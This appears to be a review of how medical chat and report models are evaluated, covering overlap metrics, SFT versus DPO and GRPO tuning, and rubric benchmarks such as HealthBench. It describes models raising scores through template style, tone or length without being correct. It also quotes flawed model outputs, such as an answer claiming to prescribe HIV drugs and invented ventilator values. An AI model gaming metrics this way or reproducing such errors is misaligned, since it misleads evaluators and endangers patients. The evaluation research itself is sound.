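Even so, the metrics misjudged the AI model. The average ranks below follow from the published counts of first to fourth places.

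| Author of the report | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | Average rank from radiologists | Average rank from dentists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior radiologists | 0.36 | 0.54 | 1.40 | 1.60 |
| AI model | 0.30 | 0.47 | 3.08 | 2.60 |
| Intermediate radiologists | 0.23 | 0.41 | 2.25 | 2.75 |
| Novice radiologists | 0.07 | 0.28 | 3.28 | 3.05 |

The AI model scored higher than the intermediate radiologists on both metrics. The dentists rated the two almost equally, but the expert radiologists ranked the model well below the intermediate group and only a little above the novices. In each of the four dental specialties, the model's reported findings contained more than twice as many errors as the intermediate radiologists'.

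Wu and colleagues suggest that template phrases raised the model's scores without making its findings correct. In one example, its report opens with the hospital's stock sentence and describes a cyst in the right general area, but gives the cyst's size as 11.5 by 10.5 mm instead of 20.4 by 9.9 mm and places a root canal filling in the wrong tooth. The model had learned the hospital's style from supervised fine-tuning, and matching that style raises the scores whether or not the details are right.

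On the human reports alone, both metrics would have seemed to work well, since they ranked the three groups of radiologists correctly. The error appeared only with a model that had learned to imitate the references. A medical chat model fine-tuned on doctors' replies from a consultation website has had the same kind of training.

### When the reference contains facts the model never saw

In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026) examined a different problem with references. A discharge summary describes a hospital stay and sets out what should happen next. The physician who writes it may know about decisions or conversations missing from the earlier notes, so a model given only those notes lacks this information.

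The researchers used a language model to split physicians' summaries of 200 hospital stays into 33,522 separate facts. They found support in the earlier notes for only 18.8% of these facts, compared with about two thirds of the facts in summaries by two AI models. Even a perfect summary of the notes would therefore have missed about four fifths of the physicians' facts.

For each stay, Dua and colleagues then measured how far the model and the physician agreed on supported facts and, separately, on unsupported ones. For Llama-3.3-70B, the ROUGE-L score had a Spearman correlation of 0.49 with agreement on unsupported facts but only 0.10 with agreement on supported facts. For BLEU-4, the figures were 0.43 and 0.04. The pattern was the same for three other models, so in this task both scores are weak indicators of how well a model has summarised the information it was given.

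This may be partly because unsupported facts make up most of each reference, and so supply most of the words that a model's summary can match. Unsupported facts are not necessarily wrong, since many could be follow-up plans or the physician's own conclusions. For 86 of the stays, the notes were too long for the models, so the models received only the earliest notes. But among the other 114 stays, the share of supported facts was even lower, at 14.3%.

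The study did not compare the metrics with human ratings of quality. It measured agreement by using a language model to extract and match the facts. Five clinicians checked a small sample and agreed with 19 of 20 decisions about support and 19 of 20 about matching. The results therefore show what kind of content affects the metrics, but they don't show which summaries physicians would prefer.

### How far these results apply to chat

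Overlap scores follow human judgement most closely when there are few good ways to word an answer and the reference contains what a good answer needs. Dental reports come close to meeting both conditions. In the hospital study, the note narrowed down the correct answer and clinicians had written the references carefully. Open questions from patients can be answered well in many different words, and replies scraped from consultation websites often leave out things a good answer needs.

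Dental reports, discharge summaries and the clinical summaries in Van Veen and colleagues' study are mostly documents for clinicians, with conventional wording and content largely determined by a scan or set of notes. Because these texts are not chat, the correlations between overlap scores and human judgement in these studies should not be used to defend a BLEU score for a chat model. The failures in these studies are more relevant, because a chat model can also learn the usual style without getting the details right, and an online doctor's reply can also contain things that nobody could infer from the patient's message.

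The hospital questions are closer to chat because a patient or relative asks and the system replies in plain language. But most people who ask a chatbot about a symptom do not supply a hospital note containing the answer. The questions in *MORQA* and the rare-disease study are even closer to chat, and ROUGE-L's item-level correlations with human judgement on them were between 0.12 and 0.33. None of these studies tested a conversation in which the model could ask for more information. If the reference is a direct answer, a sensible clarifying question will share few words with it.

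A developer with carefully written references could reasonably use BERTScore to sort a large group of very different systems, as long as their answers are about the same length. The hospital study supports that use, but it offers much less support for comparing a model before and after preference tuning, because tuning can change the length and style of every answer. Before relying on an overlap score for that comparison, the developer would need to have physicians judge a sample of answers from both versions and check that the score favours the version they prefer.

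## The same model compared before and after preference tuning

The most direct way to find out what preference tuning does to a medical model is to save a copy just before that stage and give both versions the same questions. Few researchers have done exactly this. Some compare the tuned model with the model before any fine-tuning, which mixes the effect of preference tuning with any effect of SFT. Others use only language models to judge the answers.

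### Soothing answers and shared words

Tsai and Chen started with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small general model from Meta. They first trained it with SFT on about 60,000 online consultations in which a language model had made the doctors' replies more empathetic. For the second stage, they used about 50,000 other consultations, in which GPT-4o-mini had rewritten each patient's question to express fear, anxiety, embarrassment, frustration or distrust, and each doctor's reply to soothe that emotion. They ran this stage separately with SFT, DPO and KTO. SFT used only the soothing rewrites, while DPO and KTO also used the doctors' original replies as rejected answers.

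They tested every version on about 7,000 consultations from a different website, which they had rewritten in the same way. They measured each answer's overlap with both the doctors' replies and the soothing rewrites. The table gives BLEU-1, which counts only single-word matches. Emollama, a language model specialised in emotion, scored how empathetic, comforting and reassuring each answer was.

| Version of the model | BLEU-1 against doctors' replies | BLEU-1 against soothing rewrites | Mean emotion score |
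|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.8 | 17.6 | 0.54 |
| Original, prompted to respond emotionally | 12.3 | 17.5 | 0.64 |
| After the first stage (SFT) | 13.8 | 19.8 | 0.65 |
| First stage, then SFT | 27.3 | 44.6 | 0.63 |
| First stage, then DPO | 17.6 | 26.7 | 0.65 |
| First stage, then KTO | 27.5 | 44.1 | 0.63 |

In the second training stage, DPO left the model's emotion score at 0.65 and raised its BLEU-1 overlap with the doctors' replies from 13.8 to 17.6, even though those replies were the rejected answers. A second round of SFT raised overlap much more and lowered the emotion score slightly. So although DPO ended with less overlap and a slightly higher emotion score than SFT, it did not trade one for the other relative to the model it started from.

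The gap between DPO and SFT was even wider against the soothing rewrites, the kind of text DPO treated as preferred, so the doctors' brisk style doesn't explain the gap either. DPO only has to make such text more likely relative to the doctors' replies, so the model's own wording can stay quite different from both. KTO used the same labels as DPO but scored almost the same as SFT, so the labels alone cannot have caused the lower overlap.

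The emotion scores also need some caution because they measure how much emotional content an answer has, not whether a frightened patient would find it helpful. No patient or clinician rated the answers. Prompting the original model without any training achieved most of the improvement. The highest mean score, 0.67, came from applying DPO to the original model without the first stage. SFT on the same data scored 0.64 and again had the higher BLEU-1, 27.3 against 23.8.

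Tsai and Chen treated BLEU and ROUGE as measures of medical knowledge. They suggest that, because both answers in each pair already contained plenty of knowledge, DPO improved these scores less. Their published sample answers show more about the medical content than the scores do. One patient describes burning, pins and needles and severe pain in the feet, and asks if a test could show whether the nerves are dead or only damaged. The SFT model suggests neuropathy, a neurologist, an MRI scan of the spine and two possible drugs. The DPO model offers an appointment, "some steps" that it never lists, and unspecified "medications and lifestyle adjustments", but does not answer the question about a test.

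Another patient fears they have HIV after a condom broke, despite several negative tests over the following three months. The SFT model's answer has 99 words and includes the meaningless statement that not everyone with HIV "will develop HIV". The DPO model's answer has 185 words, many of them reassurance, and says it will prescribe antiretroviral medication. A chat model cannot prescribe anything, and preventive HIV treatment has to start within about 72 hours of exposure. That mistake would not lower a score for emotional content. BLEU might fall, but mainly because the answer is so long.

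### Physicians' choices in infertility care

Liu and colleagues had physicians compare a model before and after its last stage of training. They fine-tuned OpenBioLLM-8B, a medical model built on Llama 3, on the records of infertility patients at one Chinese hospital. The records contained decisions but no detailed explanations, so a language model wrote explanations for the training answers, guided by six cases that two experts had prepared. The researchers then trained separate copies of the fine-tuned model with DPO and GRPO on a smaller set of cases that included many rare and confusing ones.

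GRPO narrowly had the best automatic scores. Its average accuracy on infertility type, treatment strategy and ovarian stimulation regimen was 77.1%, compared with 76.7% for SFT and 76.0% for DPO. It matched the recorded treatment strategy more often than SFT did (76.5% against 73.8%), but the recorded regimen slightly less often (62.4% against 63.7%).

The average also doesn't show some large changes in F1 score for individual treatments. For standard ICSI, in which a technician injects a single sperm into the egg, the score fell from 60.1 to 54.2 after GRPO. For a treatment that includes testing embryos for a single-gene disease, it rose from 56.0 to 76.9.

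These metrics count decisions that match the hospital record. They are not overlap scores, so the study provides no direct evidence about BLEU or ROUGE. They share one weakness with overlap scores, because a sound decision counts as an error if the hospital's physician made a different one. Liu and colleagues point out that several stimulation regimens may suit the same patient.

Physicians with experience in reproductive medicine then reviewed 100 cases without knowing where the answers came from. They rated the SFT and GRPO answers and picked the best among those two and a third based on the plan in the patient's record.

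| | SFT | GRPO | Recorded plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen as the best answer | 51.2% | 26.2% | 22.7% |
| Diagnostic accuracy (1 to 5) | 4.04 | 3.99 | not rated |
| Clinical reasoning (1 to 5) | 4.17 | 4.08 | not rated |
| Feasibility of treatment (1 to 5) | 4.21 | 4.09 | not rated |
| Irrelevant or made-up content | 18.6% | 15.0% | not rated |

SFT won about two thirds of the choices that went to either model, but its ratings were only about a tenth of a point higher. The differences were statistically significant but small, with a Cohen's d (the average difference divided by the standard deviation) of 0.22 for reasoning and 0.25 for feasibility. If the differences between paired ratings follow a bell curve, SFT would have the higher rating in about 60% of cases, almost always by less than one point. Choosing a best answer counts a narrow win the same as a clear one, so the 51.2% figure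 overstates SFT's advantage.

The physicians also preferred the model whose answers more often contained irrelevant or invented material. The difference was 3.6 percentage points, and Liu and colleagues report no significance test for it. If the difference is real, a developer who followed the physicians' overall choice would have picked the version that produces such material slightly more often.

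The result is weaker evidence against preference tuning than it might seem. GRPO's reward came from matching recorded decisions, not from comparisons of whole answers, and it did not depend on the explanations that the physicians could read and rate. Liu and colleagues suggest that the explanations drifted during GRPO because nothing constrained them, whereas SFT had trained the model to imitate explanations directly. GRPO also trained the model to match the recorded plans, which were the answers that physicians chose least often.

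The physicians never saw the DPO version. Their time was limited, so the researchers gave them only the SFT version and the later version with the best automatic scores. This was sensible, but it meant the researchers relied on automatic scores to choose which later version the physicians would judge. The DPO version might have done badly anyway, since DPO more than halved the share of initial diagnoses that matched the record.

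### Preference pairs with a right answer

DPO did better when each pair contrasted a correct answer with a wrong one. In *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B with SFT, then trained the best SFT version of each with DPO. One task used diagnosis and treatment questions from US medical licensing exams, with the answer options removed so that the models had to write their own answers. The preferred answer in each pair was the correct one, and the rejected answer was a wrong option picked at random.

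At least two physicians graded each answer to 410 test questions, and a third settled disagreements. They marked an answer correct if it was equivalent to the official answer or equally good.

| | Original model | After SFT | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 7% | 28% | 36% |
| Mistral-7B | 22% | 33% | 40% |

Llama3 produced about 33 more correct answers with DPO than with SFT alone, and Mistral produced about 29 more. Both gains were statistically significant. The first two physicians agreed on 97.2% of the grades, far more often than physicians usually agree about answers to patients, because they had an answer key and a narrow question to decide.

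The two answers in each pair were options from the same exam question, so they would usually have been similar in length and style, and the main difference was that one was right. The model therefore had little opportunity to learn to prefer a certain length or style instead of correctness. The results are less informative about chat, because an exam question supplies the relevant facts and has one best answer, and a model can get it right without explaining anything, noticing that the patient is frightened or asking a question.

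The same study also tested the models on sorting patients' messages to a clinic, a task closer to everyday clinical work. DPO improved Llama3 at deciding whether a physician or a medical assistant should reply (F1 rose from 0.58 to 0.74) and which messages were urgent (0.79 to 0.91). Mistral also improved at choosing who should reply, but its score for urgency changed from 0.87 to 0.85. Savage had labelled all the messages for training and testing, and the team had left out ambiguous ones, so the scores measure agreement with one physician on fairly clear cases. On a simpler task, using a fixed rule to tell urinary tract infections from similar cases, SFT had already brought both models to at least 0.97, and DPO did not improve them further.

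A model trained with SFT and then DPO has had more training than one trained with SFT alone, so the extra training could account for some of the gain. Savage and colleagues reduced this risk by training each version until its validation error levelled off. Liu and colleagues continued SFT until the validation loss stopped improving.

*Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), which covers models that interpret medical images, includes a more thorough check. The researchers searched for the best settings for SFT and DPO separately and varied the number of passes through the data. At the highest learning rate they tried, the SFT model's score fell from 0.41 after one pass to 0.37 after two. At several lower rates, it reached 0.45. Even if DPO added nothing, a DPO model would look much better compared with the SFT model trained at the highest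 rate than with one that scored 0.45.

### A wider margin without many more correct answers

DPO can succeed at its training objective and still change few answers. In *MedLLM*, Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 0.1 billion parameters, about an eightieth the size of Llama3-8B. They used SFT on multiple-choice medical questions, then applied DPO to pairs of one correct and one incorrect option.

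After preference tuning, the average margin between the log-probabilities of correct and incorrect answers grew from 0.104 to 0.540, a factor of 5.2. The correct answer went from about 1.1 times as likely as an incorrect one to about 1.7 times. Average accuracy on four tests rose only from 37.0% to 38.4%. On MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions with four options, it rose from 26.6% to 28.1%, where guessing would give 25%.

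Accuracy and the margin can diverge because accuracy depends only on which option scores highest. If the correct option starts 0.4 below the best wrong one and training narrows the gap to 0.1, the margin has improved but the answer is still wrong. If the correct option was already ahead, a bigger lead doesn't change the answer either. Rahman and colleagues conclude that DPO sharpened distinctions the model could already make and did not supply missing medical knowledge.

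In longer answers, the margin can also grow for reasons unrelated to medicine. The reward implied by DPO adds up over an answer's tokens, so researchers can check which words contribute most. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (2026) describes such a check on radiology reports, in which very little of the reward fell on the medical phrases that determine whether a report is correct. When the preferred answers were the same reference texts that developers use for SFT, DPO rewarded the style of those texts. The models got better at distinguishing preferred answers from rejected ones, but their clinical accuracy stalled.

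This may help explain why DPO worked on the exam questions. Almost every word in a short answer, such as the name of a disease, matters clinically, while many words in a 200-word reply to a patient do not. In these longer replies, DPO can widen the margin more easily through a consistent difference in tone than through a difference in one dose. Model size matters too, since Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B probably held a lot of knowledge that the much smaller model lacked.

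### When BLEU and expert ratings rise together

Overlap scores and human ratings sometimes improve together after preference tuning. Fan, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral-7B to turn informal nursing notes about heart failure patients into clear, standard ones. DPO raised BLEU from 0.173 to 0.318 and BERTScore from 0.828 to 0.891. Clinical experts reviewed 100 notes from each version, and their average rating rose from 65.2 to 79.6 out of 100 for accuracy and from 62.8 to 77.3 for completeness.

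The preferred notes and the BLEU references came from the same source, which the researchers call "GPT+Experts". The rejected notes were the untuned Mistral's versions or the original nursing notes. DPO therefore trained the model to favour the kind of text used as the BLEU references. The 84% rise in BLEU shows that the training worked as intended, but it is not independent evidence that the notes were better.

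It is also unclear how much the experts contributed to that source. The researchers describe the preferred notes as expert-verified in the abstract, but write in the limitations section that no human expert validated the pairs. They built the pairs from 7,070 of the 8,838 notes (80%), which suggests that they kept the rest for testing. But they report average scores "over all notes" and describe no separate test set, so the results may include notes from the training data.

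The expert ratings are stronger evidence because people read the notes, but the experts compared the DPO version with the untuned model, not with an SFT version. SFT on the same polished notes might have produced much of the same gain. The researchers trained a small SFT model on 500 examples but compared it with DPO only on perplexity, a measure of how predictable the text is. Perplexity was 15.2 for SFT and 14.0 for the best DPO version.

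One of their examples contains errors that an average rating can miss. The original note gives a patient's ventilator settings, including 50% oxygen and an end-expiratory pressure of 7.5. The untuned model mislabels two of the settings. In the DPO model's version, the inspiratory pressure came down "from 12 to 7.5" and the oxygen "from 60% to 50%". This confuses one pressure with another, and both starting values are made up, as is a previous ratio of breathing in to breathing out. A nurse reading this version would think the patient's need for support had changed in ways that nobody recorded. Most of the surrounding words match the reference, so the errors would barely lower the overlap scores.

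Overlap scores suit this task better than they suit chat, because the original note determines the content and the instructions set the style. The untuned model already had a ROUGE-1 of 0.735, and DPO raised it only to 0.762. BLEU rose much more because it depends more on phrasing.

Overlap can also rise without preference tuning. When Sun and colleagues used SFT alone, BLEU rose sharply but GPT-4's ratings did not improve. The table gives those ratings, which GPT-4 made on a five-point scale without knowing which model had written each answer.

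| | Before SFT | After SFT | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2.80 | 2.65 | 0.69 |
| Comprehensiveness | 3.55 | 3.30 | 0.40 |
| Helpfulness | 3.25 | 3.15 | 0.76 |
| Relevance | 2.75 | 2.60 | 0.69 |

The test was too small to rule out a real difference. If the p-values come from a standard t-test, 20 questions are enough to reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.8 to 1 point. The experiment is still a useful control. Overlap and a judge's ratings can diverge after SFT alone, so researchers who see this in a DPO model need the SFT version's scores to tell whether DPO was the cause.

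### Judges that share a source with the preferred answers

In the nursing-note study, the preferred answers and the references came from the same source, and using a model as the judge can create similar circularity. For another of their tasks, Savage and colleagues trained models to summarize hospital discharge notes in two or three sentences. GPT-4 wrote the preferred summaries, Llama2-7B wrote the rejected ones, and GPT-4 graded the results. Llama3's average grade rose from 4.21 after SFT to 4.34 after DPO, and Mistral's rose from 3.98 to 4.08.

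The gains were statistically significant, so they are unlikely to be due to chance, but they could reflect better summaries or just summaries more like GPT-4's. GPT-4's summaries were probably better than Llama2's in many ways, so learning from them may well have helped. To show how much it helped, the team would have needed physicians to grade some of the summaries. They did have physicians grade the exam answers, which makes those results considerably more convincing.

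Umucu, Solis and colleagues (2025), in *Empathy by Design*, went further in building the desired result into the pairs. They wanted models that could talk helpfully with people caring for relatives with dementia. They told one language model to write two answers to each of 1,000 questions. The preferred answer had to be friendly and simple, in 100 tokens, with no recommendations for medication or supplements. The rejected answer had to be rude, cold and technical, had to prescribe something, and could run to 200 tokens.

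A model could learn to tell these answers apart by tone, length, vocabulary or whether they name a drug. It would rarely need to judge whether the advice was right, since the instructions required accurate terminology in both. A modern chat model also wouldn't normally write anything like the rejected answers to a worried relative, so rejecting them may teach it little about choosing between two polite answers.

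The researchers applied DPO to three models and reported improvements in "human-centric" qualities, but no people rated the answers. A formula based on sentence and word length estimated readability, a model judge scored empathy, and a classifier scored formality as a stand-in for politeness.

| | Empathy before DPO | Empathy after DPO | School grade needed before | School grade needed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
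| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.696 | 0.725 | 12.7 | 12.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.522 | 0.720 | 10.4 | 9.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.707 | 0.756 | 11.9 | 9.3 |

In the text, Umucu and colleagues report that Llama's empathy rose from 0.71 to 0.83, a much larger rise than their table shows. They also say that formality increased in all the models, but Mistral's fell from 0.964 to 0.856. A fall might be desirable, since a friendly answer to a carer can be less formal without being less polite.

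The factual scores rose as well. A model judge's score for Llama's correctness increased from 0.730 to 0.782, and a separate classifier found the answers more consistent with the references. Despite its name, the third score, "Modified BERT-Score", comes from another model judge, which reads both answers and grades the facts. The scores improved even though the preference pairs did not explicitly contrast true and false statements. Shorter, simpler answers may contain fewer claims that could be wrong. But language models also wrote the test questions and their reference answers. The researchers also left out the figures for SFT, so the results don't show what DPO added to it.

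### What the pairs rewarded and who judged

The studies look less contradictory when the source of the training signal stands next to the source of the verdict.

| Study and task | What training rewarded | Who or what judged | Result after preference tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsai and Chen, patient questions | A soothing rewrite over the doctor's reply | BLEU and an emotion model | Lower overlap and slightly higher emotion score than with more SFT |
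| Liu and colleagues, infertility (GRPO) | Decisions that matched the record | Blinded physicians | Fewer choices as best answer than SFT |
| Savage and colleagues, exam questions | The correct answer over a wrong one | Physicians with an answer key | 7 to 8 points more accurate than SFT |
| Savage and colleagues, summaries | GPT-4's summary over Llama2's | GPT-4 | Slightly higher grades than SFT |
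| Fan and colleagues, nursing notes | A polished note over a rougher one | BLEU against notes from the same source, and clinical experts | Higher on both than the untuned model |
| Rahman and colleagues, multiple choice | The correct option over a wrong one | An answer key | Much wider margin and 1.4 points more accurate than SFT |
| Umucu and colleagues, dementia care | A friendly, simple answer over a rude, technical one | Model judges, a formula and classifiers | Higher empathy and correctness than the untuned model |

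Preference-tuned models mostly did well when the judge looked for what training had rewarded. Their clearest loss was in the infertility study, where physicians valued explanations that the reward had left out. A model trained towards a standard should score better on that standard, so this pattern would appear whether or not preference tuning improves medical answers in general.

Preference training and evaluation can sometimes share a standard without harm. Here, the exam answers existed before the models were trained, the models had not seen the test questions, and physicians could accept a correct answer in different words. A shared standard becomes a problem when it is one model's habits or one source's phrasing, because the score can then rise without any benefit to patients. A judge who had no part in making the preference pairs can help catch this. For a model trained to be soothing,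 the judges could be physicians asked to look only for wrong or missing advice.

None of these studies both had physicians compare SFT and DPO answers to patients' questions and calculated overlap scores for the same answers. Tsai and Chen used patients' questions but no clinicians, and Savage and colleagues had physicians but used exam questions. Preference tuning may well make a chat model's answers clinically better while making them less like the reference answers, but these experiments do not test that directly.

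## Scoring answers against physician-written criteria

Physicians in the exam study by Savage and colleagues agreed on nearly all their grades, largely because they had an answer key. A rubric is a kind of answer key for questions that have many good answers. To write one, physicians read a conversation and list what the next reply should and should not contain. They give each criterion points, positive for desirable content and negative for harmful content. A grader, usually a language model, then marks each criterion as met or not met, regardless of the answer's exact wording.

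score = points of all criteria met / sum of all positive points

An answer "meets" a negative criterion if it contains the fault, so meeting one lowers the score.

### The ibuprofen answers again

Take the patient with black stools who is using ibuprofen. Answer A was "Keep taking ibuprofen and see a doctor today", and answer B was "Take no more ibuprofen and get checked by a clinician this afternoon". A physician might write four criteria for this question:

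| Criterion | Points | Answer A (dangerous) | Answer B (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the patient to stop ibuprofen | +5 | not met | met |
| Tells the patient to be seen today | +5 | met | met |
| Names warning signs that need emergency care | +3 | not met | not met |
| Advises continuing ibuprofen | −8 | met | not met |
| Total | | −3 | 10 |
| Score | | −3/13 = −0.23 | 10/13 = 0.77 |

The overlap metrics ranked the two answers in the opposite order. The rubric also corrects the ranking of the longer answer, which repeated the reference and added "Call an ambulance if you vomit blood". ROUGE-1 and BLEU both placed that answer below A, but it gets the full 13 points on the rubric.

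A rubric that lists only desirable content scores bad advice the same as missing advice. Without the negative criterion, for example, answer A would score 5/13, or 0.38, the same as an answer that only told the patient to see a doctor today.

Evaluators must also decide how to handle scores below zero. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the official HealthBench method, in which a single answer can keep a negative score and only the average over all conversations has a floor of zero. The pseudocode in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) instead raises each negative score to zero before averaging. If answers A and B were the whole test, the first method would give 27% and the second 38%. The second method treats answer A as no worse than an empty reply.

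### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench applies this method to 5,000 conversations. *Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints* (2025) reports that 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria, just under ten per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A harder subset, HealthBench Hard, has 1,000 conversations.

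The benchmark sorts conversations into seven themes, such as emergency referrals, seeking context and responding under uncertainty. It also assigns each criterion to one of five categories: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality or following instructions. Evaluators can therefore report a model's score for each theme and category as well as its total.

Ravichandran and colleagues show how physicians can use points to express urgency. In one conversation from the Hard subset, a clinician describes a haemophilia patient with a large joint bleed whose blood pressure keeps falling despite treatment. An answer earns 10 points if it says to call for help in the first one or two sentences, and loses 10 if it never directs the clinician to emergency help. Mentioning fluids earns 7 points, and giving a specific dose of clotting factor earns 8. The assistant they tested recommended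 fluids and clotting factor but gave no dose and never said to call for help, so it scored −3 out of 25 on these four criteria. Saying to call for help at the start would have raised its score by 20 points, by earning 10 and avoiding the 10-point penalty.

In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) tested AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows above its search results, on 3,611 of HealthBench's questions in September 2026. The summaries earned 38.2% of the available points overall, with 54.2% for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness, so they left out much more than they got wrong.

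Some rubrics named a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim that an answer might make. Among the summaries with such a rubric, 22.2% contained the claim. The 38.2% figure does not reflect this, which is a good reason to report harmful content separately.

### HealthBench Professional and the problem of length

HealthBench Professional contains 525 conversations that physicians wrote while testing a chat assistant for clinicians. In about a third of them, the physicians were trying to make the assistant fail. The benchmark has 1,135 criteria, only about two per conversation.

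Its official score penalises longer answers because a model that says more will usually meet more criteria, and few rubrics deduct points for unnecessary material. In the ibuprofen example, a model could collect the three points for warning signs by listing every symptom that ever needs an ambulance. The patient would then have to search that list for the instruction to stop the drug.

Adjusting for length can change which model comes first. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (KMed Team, 2026) reports that NAVER's 31-billion-parameter medical model scored 51.5 on HealthBench Hard without the adjustment, ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 42.3, but that the order of the models changes with the adjustment.

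*InclusionMed* (InclusionMed Collaboration, 2026) tested 22 recent models on HealthBench Professional, using length-adjusted scores. The collaboration had dropped the original HealthBench after a trial in which eight models scored too closely to separate well (the standard deviation of their scores was 4 points or less). The table shows four of the ten models that ranked highest across all the collaboration's tests.

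| | Patient communication | Clinical decision-making | Safety and ethics | Medical calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.0 | 63.6 | 62.5 | 56.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.8 | 59.5 | 58.9 | 48.4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 64.4 | 52.8 | 51.0 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 61.4 | 51.2 | 21.0 | 42.6 |

All ten models scored higher on patient communication than on clinical decision-making. The communication scores come from at most 32 conversations, so small differences between models mean little there. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is close to Gemini 4 Argon on clinical decisions but 30 points behind on safety and ethics. When the collaboration sorted the criteria by what they check, seven of the ten models did worst on gathering and clarifying information.

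### When good points offset a harmful one

Adding up points lets a model make up for a dangerous mistake. Suppose the physician adds two criteria to the ibuprofen rubric: 5 points for explaining why black stools matter, and 5 for asking about other medicines. The maximum is now 23. An answer that tells the patient to keep taking ibuprofen, but does everything else on the list, gets 5 + 3 + 5 + 5 − 8 = 10 points. Answer B still gets 10 points for telling the patient to stop the drug and be seen today. Both score 0.43, although only the first answer could make the bleeding worse.

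Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, tried a different way of adding up. Their benchmark has 2,500 Chinese medical cases, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria of equal weight. An answer that meets fewer than ten gets nothing, and every criterion from the tenth onwards earns an equal share of the credit:

credit = max(0, criteria met − 9) / 21

An answer that meets nine criteria scores 0, one that meets ten scores 4.8%, one that meets twenty scores 52%, and one that meets thirty scores 100%. The 11 models tested met between 39.6% and 52.1% of the criteria on average but scored only 17.8% to 32.9% under this rule. They met general criteria, such as those on disclaimers and communication, 60.2% of the time, and criteria specific to the medical case 38.8% of the time. The threshold removes credit for answers that meet a few general criteria and little else.

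The scores are low partly because the researchers removed cases on which three earlier models met more than half of the criteria.

Zheng and colleagues based the threshold on physicians' performance. They had doctors answer 285 of the cases and other doctors grade the answers. The answers met an average of 10.19 out of 30 criteria, which Zheng and colleagues rounded to ten. The median was nine, so at least half of the physicians' answers would have received no credit. Some of those answers may have been poor, but the score measures only how much an answer covers. Doctors also write briefly, and a short answer can be sound without covering ten listed points.

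The rule also favours uneven performance. A model that meets 10 criteria in each of two cases gets an average credit of 4.8%. A model that meets 18 in the first case and 2 in the second has the same total but gets 21.4%, even though the steadier model is the better choice for a patient with the second case.

The threshold also doesn't prevent an answer from offsetting a harmful statement by meeting other criteria. ClinConsensus has no negative points, and Zheng and colleagues leave penalties for unsafe advice to future work. An answer that met 25 criteria but also recommended a fatal dose could still score 76%. A simpler safeguard is to count unsafe answers separately, as the physicians in the four-chatbot review did.

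### Errors that leave the score unchanged

A grader can only apply the criteria that physicians wrote. Suppose answer B also said "You can take aspirin for the pain instead". Aspirin can worsen stomach bleeding too, but the four-item rubric doesn't mention it, so the score would stay at 10/13.

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 to questions from HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and a third benchmark, LiveMedBench. A second language model inserted one medical error into each answer and left the rest almost unchanged. The 13 types of error included wrong doses, missed contraindications, invented evidence and false reassurance. This model did not see the criteria, so it could not target or avoid them. Twelve reviewers, including five doctors and four medical students, checked 117 of the HealthBench pairs,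 each made up of an original answer and its altered version. In 80.3% of their reviews, they judged that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment.

The researchers then scored both versions with the same rubric. On all three benchmarks, the most common result was a tie. They summarised the results with a paired AUROC:

AUROC = share of pairs in which the original scores higher + half the share of ties

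A value of 1 means the original always scores higher, and 0.5 is chance. HealthBench reached 0.599, so the original won about 20 percentage points more often than the version with the error. HealthBench Professional was close to chance, probably in part because it has so few criteria per conversation.

Some errors were much easier to detect than others. The original answer scored higher in most pairs for only three of the 13 error types. Rubrics often covered wrong treatments and failures to send a patient for urgent care, because a physician can anticipate them. Wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds were among the errors the rubrics detected least well, although the clinical reviewers strongly agreed that these mattered. A physician who writes "recommends paracetamol" may not think to add "and not 2,000 mg for a mild headache".

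A better grader would not solve the problem. Farrow and colleagues regraded 2,039 of the HealthBench pairs with two other models, and ties were still the most common result with each. In a separate test with hallucinated answers, they used very specific rubrics written by models that had information about the right answer. Removing the criteria that checked particular facts lowered the AUROC on hard cases from 0.792 to 0.662 and raised the share of ties from 3.6% to 39%. Whether a rubric catches an error depends most on whether one of its criteria covers the incorrect fact.

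They also tried two remedies. The first added a criterion for each known type of error. It caught 90.6% of invented evidence and 61.8% of treatment errors, but it also flagged real studies as invented, especially those published after the grader's training data ended. The second searched for evidence on each claim in the answer. It flagged the inserted error in about 78% of 380 pairs that had tied, but it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had verified those originals, so some of the flags may have been correct.

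Inserted errors differ somewhat from the errors models make on their own. A model that gets a dose wrong may also be wrong about the patient's condition, and the rubric could catch that second mistake even if it missed the first. The study is therefore a hard test of rubrics, but it is relevant to preference tuning, which can introduce a single false statement into a mostly sound answer.

### Faults in the criteria

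Physicians who know the right answer can still write criteria that are hard to score. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, had GPT-5.4 check all 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional against a list of common faults. It flagged 29.6% as non-atomic, meaning they combine several requirements, and 65.4% as misaligned or rigid, meaning they grade the wrong thing, contain a mistaken assumption or require something the question did not call for.

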